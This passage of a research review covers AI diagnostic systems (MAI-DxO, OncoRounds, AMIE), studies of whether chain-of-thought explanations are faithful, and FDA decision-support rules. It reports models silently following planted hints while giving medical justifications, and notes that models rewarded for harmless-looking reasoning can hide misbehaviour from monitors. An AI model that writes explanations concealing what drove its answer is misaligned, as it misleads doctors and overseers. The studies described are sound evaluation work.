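- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
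- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate among these roles, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, fixated on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

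### Results against physicians

King and Nori announced the first results in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 American and British physicians averaged 20%. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases and spent about 12 minutes on each. They could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, partly because a search could have turned up the published answer.

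King and Nori also reported that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians. This was true of a version with a spending limit, which reached 79.9% accuracy with about $2,400 of tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. The version with the headline score ran several panels on each case and had another panel choose among their answers, and its tests cost more than the physicians', at $7,184 per case.

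The later version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, made the comparison fairer by testing physicians with textbooks and online references as well as without them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied the paper, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main scores. On the 304 journal cases, MAI-DxO scored 83%, while physicians scored 36% with references and 22% without, so references closed 14 points of the 61-point gap.

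The study also added more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, there were 325 of these cases. They partly address the objection that success on the original benchmark's rare and puzzling diseases might not carry over to ordinary ones.

The gap is still hard to interpret because the study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, while most of the journal cases would normally involve specialists. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, and that may be the right decision even if the doctor could not have named the cancer. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The results do suggest that such a system could help a generalist who has no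 specialist to call.

The simulation is also easier than practice because the Gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out facts. All the journal patients were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Their cost measure covers only money, so it leaves out the pain of a biopsy and the hours a patient with a torn aorta might lose waiting for a result. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would have received better treatment.

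### Stopping too early

The Microsoft results suggest that models investigate well, but Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Their benchmark, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult blood cancer cases, which a haematologist wrote from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. Many of the patients had relapsed or had already received a transplant.

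Each case has three rounds. The patient first comes to an outpatient clinic, then enters hospital for scans and biopsies, and finally needs a long-term treatment plan based on genetic tests and treatment history. In every round, a model can request one piece of information at a time. When it stops making requests, it gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded each part by majority vote against the haematologist's reference answer, with one point for correct, half a point for partly correct and none for wrong. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average of the scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. The 32 models averaged 56.3%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

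| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average overall score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

In the last round, several models requested only one or two items before answering. They did not request genetic results or the patient's response to earlier treatment, although these often determine which treatment a patient with leukaemia should get. Doctors call this search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. A related error, premature closure, is accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly.

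Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a model that knows more about leukaemia will also know which tests to request. A direct test would give the same models the complete records and see how much their scores improved. The measure of information obtained also counts every available item equally, although a good doctor would skip some. The missing genetic results are stronger evidence for the conclusion, since the reference diagnoses in the last round depended on them.

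The models also seemed to get stuck on early diagnoses, an error called anchoring. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the last round. But about half of the diagnoses that started out correct were no longer rated correct by then, mostly because the answer key had become more demanding. In one case, 29 models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder in the first round. It then developed into acute myeloid leukaemia, and models recognised the change, but 26 of the 29 got only partial credit or none in the last round. They typically lost credit for leaving out the genetic subtype and risk group, not for sticking with a wrong disease. Their level of detail had been adequate earlier but was now too vague for choosing a treatment.

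Models varied widely in how often they corrected a poor first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its incorrect or incomplete first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B, an open model, corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that anchoring on a first diagnosis is a fixed property of all language models, which is what Braitsch and colleagues suggest by calling the deficit structural.

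The models' written reasoning gave little sign that they had stopped gathering information early. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the chains of thought of 17 models and found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of them. It judged each chain against the information the model had at the time, and the researchers did not count incomplete investigation as an error because they measured it separately. A chain of thought can therefore contain no reasoning errors and still omit a test that would have changed the conclusion.

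All 32 models did worst at listing alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues caution that alternatives are the most subjective part to grade. However, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that a separate study by Rao and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open*, also found high accuracy on the final diagnosis and weaker lists of alternatives. This weakness can contribute to early stopping, because a model that hasn't considered a second type of leukaemia has no reason to request the test that would distinguish it from the first.

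OncoRounds covers only one specialty. The researchers did not have doctors take the test, so nobody knows what a good haematologist would score under the same rules. They relied on earlier research to compare the models' errors with those of novice clinicians.

### AMIE and real patients

In both benchmarks, software supplies the findings. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system, goes further by interviewing patients. Google has tested it in simulations from the start. In August, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version that holds live video consultations in simulated settings.

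In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of AMIE in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. According to 凤凰网, 98 patients answered AMIE's questions about their symptoms and medical history by text chat from home before an appointment. The doctor seeing them could read the conversation or a summary beforehand. A physician watched every chat live.

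The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat under the preset safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). This is encouraging, but 98 chats are too few to rule out rare dangers. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean many stops in a clinic that sees thousands of patients. Without a supervisor, the chats that needed correction might have ended differently.

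The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE took better histories than a nurse or a questionnaire would have. It took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians also wrote better treatment plans than AMIE did. A doctor planning treatment has usually examined the patient and may know what the patient can afford or has refused before.

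Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at the same medical centre. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reported in late October that Microsoft had given no start date.

### The model and the procedure around it

Different models can take Microsoft's test with or without MAI-DxO, so we can estimate how much of its success comes from the panel of roles by comparing each model's scores. The table combines figures from Nori and colleagues with those 凤凰网 gives for the *Science* study. All the scores are for the journal cases.

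| Year | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
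| 2026 | MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the model. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 under the same simple prompt added 29 points, while adding the panel to o3 added 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 gained 4.3 points from the panel. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across the models in the 2025 study was 11 points. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) also credits much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models.

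The panel can still change the outcome of individual cases. 凤凰网 describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, easy bruising and bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague combination of causes. With MAI-DxO, it connected the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. The researchers credit Dr. Challenger with preventing this kind of fixation, but examples they chose can't show how much each role contributes.

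The procedure's clearest benefit is lower cost, which fell by 40% for o3 and 35% for GPT-5. But even this comparison is biased towards the panel, because the simple prompt in the 2025 study told models to ask for enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money. Adding a sentence that asked o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have produced some of the same saving.

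On Microsoft's benchmark, o3 and GPT-5 spent heavily on tests, while the models in OncoRounds requested too little information. The rules may partly explain the difference, since models could order several tests in one turn on Microsoft's benchmark but had to make separate requests in OncoRounds. OncoRounds cases also required more detail in each round. Current models are thus good at recognising a disease, even a rare one, from findings they have obtained, but less reliable at judging how much more information they need.

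A procedure might correct that judgement more easily than it could supply missing medical knowledge. For example, a hospital could prevent a system from recommending leukaemia treatment until it had read the genetic results. Braitsch and colleagues gave all their models the same plain instructions and did not test such safeguards. They cite an experiment by Ke and colleagues in which a group of model instances, one acting as devil's advocate, raised accuracy from 0% to 76% on difficult cases. The starting score of zero suggests that the models were already known to get these cases wrong, so the improvement on ordinary patients would probably be much smaller.

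## Whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

When a model advises scanning a man's aorta and writes out its reasons, his doctor can use them to check the advice, by confirming that blood pressure differs between his arms, that a torn aorta can cause such a difference, and that these facts justify a scan. The doctor can also use the reasons to find out what led the model to its advice, which would help in judging whether to trust it with the next patient.

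A reader who wants to check a model's advice needs only stated reasons that are true and sufficient, however the model arrived at them. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. But a reader who wants to know what led to the advice needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what determined the answer. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

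A model can write a sound argument that played no part in producing its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use that argument to check the diagnosis. But the argument doesn't show that the model relied on similarity, which could produce a wrong answer when a patient who resembles those cases has a different disease.

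Faithfulness matters most when something other than the medical evidence may have influenced the answer. Suppose the doctor tells the model that the man is probably having an ordinary heart attack, and the model agrees, citing his electrocardiogram and the short time since the pain began. The doctor may take this as an independent second opinion, but the model would have recommended a scan if the doctor had not suggested a diagnosis. Checking the stated reasons would not reveal this influence, because they are all true.

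Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the explanation must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. They concede that the last condition is not strictly required, and it is an odd one, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Most experiments try to test the other three.

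Researchers can test these conditions fairly directly with internal traces, like the one of the pre-eclampsia answer, but they need access to the model's weights. With commercial models, outside researchers usually have to change the input and see whether the answer and the explanation change together.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to three commercial models and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning. They then added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. The hint named the right option in one version and a wrong option in another. A program searched the explanations for phrases that credited the hint.

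| | ChatGPT 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option named in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Following the hint was somewhat reasonable, since the prompt stated it as a fact and a user who supplies an answer may want it explained. But ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the hint, and gave medical grounds for options that they usually rejected without it. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it chose the wrong option in 80% of cases whether or not it did so. When the hint was right, none of the models acknowledged it.

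The program could have missed subtle acknowledgements, although its results matched the researchers' own on the sample they checked by hand. The limit of a few sentences also left little room to discuss the hint, but busy doctors often read only a short explanation.

Other influences had little effect on these models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. In earlier research that Barez and colleagues describe, this kind of pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on some tasks, and their explanations never mentioned it. Newer models therefore seem less affected by such patterns, though they still follow an explicit suggestion.

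Whether a reader learns about a hint also depends on which text they see, and many products show only a reasoning model's answer or a summary of its chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 general questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

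Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than chains of thought and leave most things out. Either way, someone reading the answer doesn't learn about the hint. When the hint was a user's own suggestion, the models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases, less often than most other kinds of hint. That is worrying for doctors, who often mention the diagnosis they suspect when asking for advice.

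The exact rates are best treated with caution. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The same model can also get different results in different studies. DeepSeek-R1, for example, acknowledged hints 39% of the time in one earlier test and 59% in another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a hint that influenced the answer and still be faithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. Allowing more computation for each question raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint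 can affect the answer through the chain of thought without appearing in it, for example by changing which evidence the model discusses.

Their objection is right about what the test can prove, but it matters less to a doctor relying on one answer. If a suggested diagnosis changed which findings the model discussed, the doctor needs to know that, even if those findings did contribute to the answer.

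### Removing one finding at a time

If a model cites a finding as a reason for its answer, removing that finding might be expected to change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues tested this on the same 100 questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation in the question and asked the model again. They call this removing a reasoning step, although they removed evidence from the question.

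Removing a stated step changed the answer 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the stated steps did not cause the answers. Accuracy fell for all three models, by two points for ChatGPT, eight for Claude and five for Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless report that removals helped the models more often than they hurt, because they compare percentages of very different totals. For ChatGPT, a removal made 5% of its 92 correct answers incorrect and 31% of its eight incorrect answers correct, a loss of four or five correct answers and a gain of two or three.

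The researchers' own example shows why a model's answer can stay the same after a finding is removed from the case. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles (fluid-filled spaces) that contain microbes. Together these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which mentioned that he had been in hospital several times because of his infections. Even without any mention of infections, his hair and blood cells would have pointed to the same diagnosis.

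The man with chest pain shows how this kind of test can mislead. Suppose a model recommends a scan because of his back pain and his unequal blood pressures, and that either finding alone would be enough. If one finding is removed, the model still recommends a scan because of the other. Removing each in turn would therefore make it seem that neither mattered, although removing both would change the advice. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals can miss such combinations and suggest removing several steps at once.

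Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar method on 150 MedQA questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma-27B. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and calculated a Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS):

*CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changed the answer) / (all cited concepts)*

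In a worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single abnormal vessel leaving her heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and therefore chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely test finding. It cited five concepts.

| Cited concept | Where it appears | Answer after removal |
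|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | In the case, as the jaw and palate | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | In the case, as the abnormal vessel | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | In the case | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Only in the model's answer | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as the option the model chose | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. But only the first three concepts describe findings in the case. DiGeorge syndrome was the model's conclusion, so the case contained nothing to remove. Low parathyroid hormone was one of the answer options, and deleting that option would have forced the model to choose another. If the researchers deleted nothing, the answer must have changed for some other reason, such as random variation between runs. Counting only the findings in the case gives a score of 1/3.

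Across all the models and questions, the average score was 0.233, which Bolla and colleagues report as 23.3% of cited concepts being causally necessary. Random variation could account for part of this score. When they asked OpenBioLLM-8B an unchanged question ten times, it gave the same answer in only 73% of runs. About 27% of its answers would therefore differ even with no concept removed, and its score was 0.28. MedGemma gave the same answer 96% of the time and scored 0.23, so chance explains much less of its result. Repeating the unchanged question as a comparison would show how much of each score is due to chance.

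Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers had lower scores than incorrect ones, 0.212 against 0.398. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the models used all the evidence they cited. A clear case contains several findings that point to one disease, so removing any one of them does not change the correct answer. A wrong answer is often close to a guess, so a small change can alter it. This would also explain why models scored lower on questions where their repeated answers agreed.

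Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Much of this gap probably comes from wording, since one model may write "cardiac anomalies" where another writes "single great vessel". Repeated answers from the same model to the same question shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts.

### Changing the patient's details

Researchers can also replace a finding instead of removing it, then check whether the explanation mentions the new one. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical sections of a general exam. They changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". After each edit, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the new detail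 and whether the answer changed. The table combines 10,615 results from 11 open models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, but its explanation was still about acute mountain sickness and so didn't match the question. Acetazolamide is also used to treat the chronic form.

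Xu and colleagues use the 72.9% as their main measure of how disconnected the written reasoning is from the question. But most of those answers should have stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits and agreed that 98.5% left the original answer defensible or at least did not clearly overturn it. The remaining complaint is that the chain didn't mention the new detail, but a good doctor wouldn't mention every detail either. If an explanation had ignored the patient's age before the edit, we learn little from its failure to mention the new age. The figure would be more informative if it covered only cases where the original chain had cited the detail that the researchers then changed.

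Counting words could also miss a detail that the model had paraphrased, so Xu and colleagues had another model judge whether each chain used the new information, regardless of wording. The result was almost the same, at 74.3%. Two of the models wrote only about 21 words per answer, compared with about 160 across all the models, so they had little room to mention anything. Excluding these two lowers the original figure to 68.5%.

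The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithful explanations. About 85% of the answers that changed came with a chain of thought that never mentioned the altered detail. For example, changing a patient's age could change the answer without the age appearing among the reasons. Both clinicians judged ten of the 75 changed answers they reviewed to be harmful. In one, a change in the patient's demographic details turned an urgent answer into a non-urgent one, although the symptoms resembled sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The models changed their answers almost as often after edits that were meant to be harmless, so some of these changes may have come from a general sensitivity to wording, which the explanations also did not reveal.

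Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning chains. They cut off the end, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two neighbouring steps, then let the model continue. Accuracy changed by 1.6 points or less in 11 of the 14 models. However, each model could still see the question and solve it again from the beginning. Many of the edits were also mild. A chain about mountain sickness, for example, may contain no number to change, and swapping two steps may not affect the argument.

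In a third test, nine of the open models did no better when asked to reason step by step than when they answered directly, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. Combined with the other results, this suggests that these models did not need their written reasoning for exam questions. Liévin and colleagues' results for InstructGPT agree with this, but Freyer and colleagues found a large gain from reasoning for Kimi K2.5. The 11 open models in Xu and colleagues' main analysis are small, with at most 14 billion weights, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but saved only their answers, so the 72.9% doesn't cover them.

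Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning it did not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative explanation can still help a reader check the answer.

### Whether readers can tell

Readers cannot see what happened inside a model, so they judge its explanation by how accurate, complete and clear it seems. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had each of their three models write short replies to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

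| | ChatGPT 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences among the three models in accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The laypeople found Gemini easiest to understand, although the physicians rated it least accurate and least complete. Among ChatGPT's replies, those the physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to follow (a correlation of −0.37).

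The groups rated different qualities, so the scores do not show that laypeople would have missed an error if asked to look for one. The ten laypeople were also young, averaging about 25, and agreement within each group was only moderate. This part of the study also does not measure faithfulness, although the study's summary describes the physicians as assessing it. The physicians rated accuracy and logic, and an expert can't tell from a single reply whether its stated reasons produced the advice.

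### The dispute over chains of thought as explanations

Medical AI researchers often rely on chains of thought to show how a system works. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and had GPT-4o sort them by the claims they made. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35 (40%). Barez and colleagues argue that such claims need separate evidence, because a chain can look transparent while leaving out what determined the answer.

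One reason to expect a model's explanation to differ from how it reached its answer is that the model performs many computations in parallel, while text presents steps one at a time. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying digits. That method is a valid way to check the sum, but it wasn't how the model had found it. A model may also compute the same answer in several ways, so a step in its written reasoning may describe a computation it did perform but didn't need for the answer.

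Training can make a model's explanations less reliable as evidence of how it reached its answer. When developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

Some researchers give chains of thought more credit. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the usual tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Others point out that a model cannot solve a hard enough problem without writing down intermediate results, so in those cases the chain is part of the computation and its contents affect what follows. Kimi K2.5's gain on MedQA fits this argument, but some models also do better when they write meaningless filler before answering. Part of the benefit of a long chain may therefore come from the extra computation, whatever the words mean.

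A chain of thought may also be useful for oversight without being a full explanation. Researchers call a chain monitorable if a reader can detect a particular behaviour from it, such as the model following a hint. A hospital checking whether a patient's insurance status affected a model's advice would only need the chain to reveal that influence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that showing a chain is monitorable should not count as evidence that it is faithful to the model's reasoning, or vice versa.

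*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses different tests for monitorability and faithfulness. For monitorability, the researchers change something that alters the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the chain of thought alone. For faithfulness, another model reads the answer and the chain for one question and predicts the answer to a slightly altered question. The chain scores higher if reading it improves the prediction. For example, if a model says it recommended a scan because of the man's unequal pressures, the explanation should help predict its advice for a patient whose pressures match.

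The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues recommend using chains for communication and monitoring. Both want several kinds of test. They mainly disagree about how much to trust a chain before anyone has tested it, which probably depends on the task. A model that has to calculate a dose over several steps is more likely to depend on what it writes than one that recognises a textbook disease at once. Even in a calculation, the answer can fail to follow from the written steps, as Claude's dose for the child on dialysis did in Hambrick and colleagues' test.

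Since results vary so much by model, users would benefit from tests of the product they use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists what developers could publish. Tests with hints can detect reasons that a model invents after choosing its answer. Deleting or changing steps can show whether the answer depended on them, and paraphrasing the chain of thought can show whether its exact wording carries hidden information. No leading developer reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures.

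### Checking an explanation against an expert's steps

Whatever produced an answer, an expert can still check whether the explanation contains what a good argument needs. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built a test for this called MedThink-Bench. Medical experts chose 500 difficult questions from public sets and wrote out the reasoning steps for each. A judge model then compares every expert step with the tested model's whole explanation and decides whether the explanation supports it:

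*reasoning score = (expert steps that the explanation supports) / (all expert steps)*

An expert's reasoning about the man with chest pain might have five steps: (1) his electrocardiogram shows the pattern of a heart attack; (2) his back pain and unequal blood pressures suggest a torn aorta; (3) a tear can produce the same electrocardiogram; (4) the clot-dissolving drug could kill him if he has a tear; and (5) he therefore needs a scan first. An explanation that recommends the drug because of his electrocardiogram, the early treatment and his lack of previous strokes supports only the first step, so it would score 0.2. This kind of checking can therefore catch what a true but incomplete explanation leaves out.

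The judge was much more reliable with the expert steps. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores for 12 models with those of human experts. With the expert steps, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the model. Without them, it was between 0.01 and 0.27, and the judge gave every model a high average score, from 0.82 to 0.91. Without a reference, a model seems to give fluent explanations high scores as readily as people do. With the expert steps and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, grading took 52 minutes, compared with about 62 hours for the experts.

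The method also found correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly sound reasoning. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score, 0.759 according to the experts, but chose the correct option only 38.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score but chose correctly 69.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues consider the reasoning score a better guide to medical ability. A patient might reasonably disagree, because a model can include most of the necessary steps and still miss the one that decides the treatment.

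The formula helps explain the mismatch because it gives credit for each expert step that appears, deducts nothing for false statements, and weights all steps equally. A long explanation that covers many possibilities can therefore score well even if its conclusion is wrong. In one case, the judge also mistakenly credited an idea that the model had considered and rejected. A stricter score would require the decisive steps and deduct points for false ones, as physician-written rubrics can.

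Comparing a model's explanation with steps an expert wrote beforehand tests whether the explanation is adequate, but cannot show whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model could recognise a familiar question, choose the answer at once and then write every step the expert listed. The method is practical for comparing products before a hospital buys one, but not for checking an explanation about a new patient, because no expert has written the steps for that case.

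### The American rule on advice that doctors can review

American law makes a doctor's ability to review software's advice a condition for exempting it from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets it. The agency issued this version on January 29, 2026, replacing one from earlier that month. Like other FDA guidance, it describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

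1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as the waveform of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

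A chatbot that advises patients fails the third criterion, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. FDA treats decision support for patients as a device, although under other policies it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. Advice about the man with chest pain would fail the fourth criterion, because the guidance excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, in which a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

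A model that suggests possible diagnoses to a family doctor for a patient with months of fatigue has a better chance. The FDA gives a similar example of software that lists diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review and finalise. The software may offer a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable.

Whether the model's explanation would satisfy the fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for the advice, a clear argument with sources may largely satisfy the criterion, even if the model wrote it after choosing its answer. If it means whatever led the software to its advice, the explanation has to be faithful, and the experiments give little reason to assume that it is.

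The FDA recommends that developers provide more than an explanation of each answer, though it does not clearly require that explanation to be faithful. Developers should describe the software's purpose and intended users, the information it needs, its general method, the data it is based on and the results of clinical validation. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Developers may use other approaches that also allow independent review.

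A chain of thought contains little of this information. It can't show how often the system is wrong or whether its developers tested it on similar patients. The data requirement is especially hard to meet for a general-purpose model because developers rarely disclose what they trained it on. A company could put the general description in the product's labelling, but the model would still have to report what is missing from each case. The models in OncoRounds often failed to request results they needed, which suggests that they would also fail to list those results as missing.

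An explanation alone therefore doesn't appear to meet the condition. A product that includes one could meet it if each claim links to the patient's record or a current guideline and the doctor has time to read them. The doctor would also have to check the record for findings that the explanation leaves out. The review would be more independent if the doctor wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the model's and kept it out of the prompt. The model then couldn't simply repeat the doctor's suggestion, and the doctor would have their own judgement to compare with its advice.

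## How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A doctor with no time to check a model's explanation may want to know how sure the model is. Suppose it recommends the clot-dissolving drug for the man with chest pain. If it puts the chance that this is right at 60%, the doctor has a reason to look again, but at 99% the doctor might go ahead. The number is useful only if answers given at 99% are right more often than answers given at 60%. The most dangerous result is a confident error, a wrong answer with no sign of doubt to prompt a check.

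### Where a confidence figure comes from

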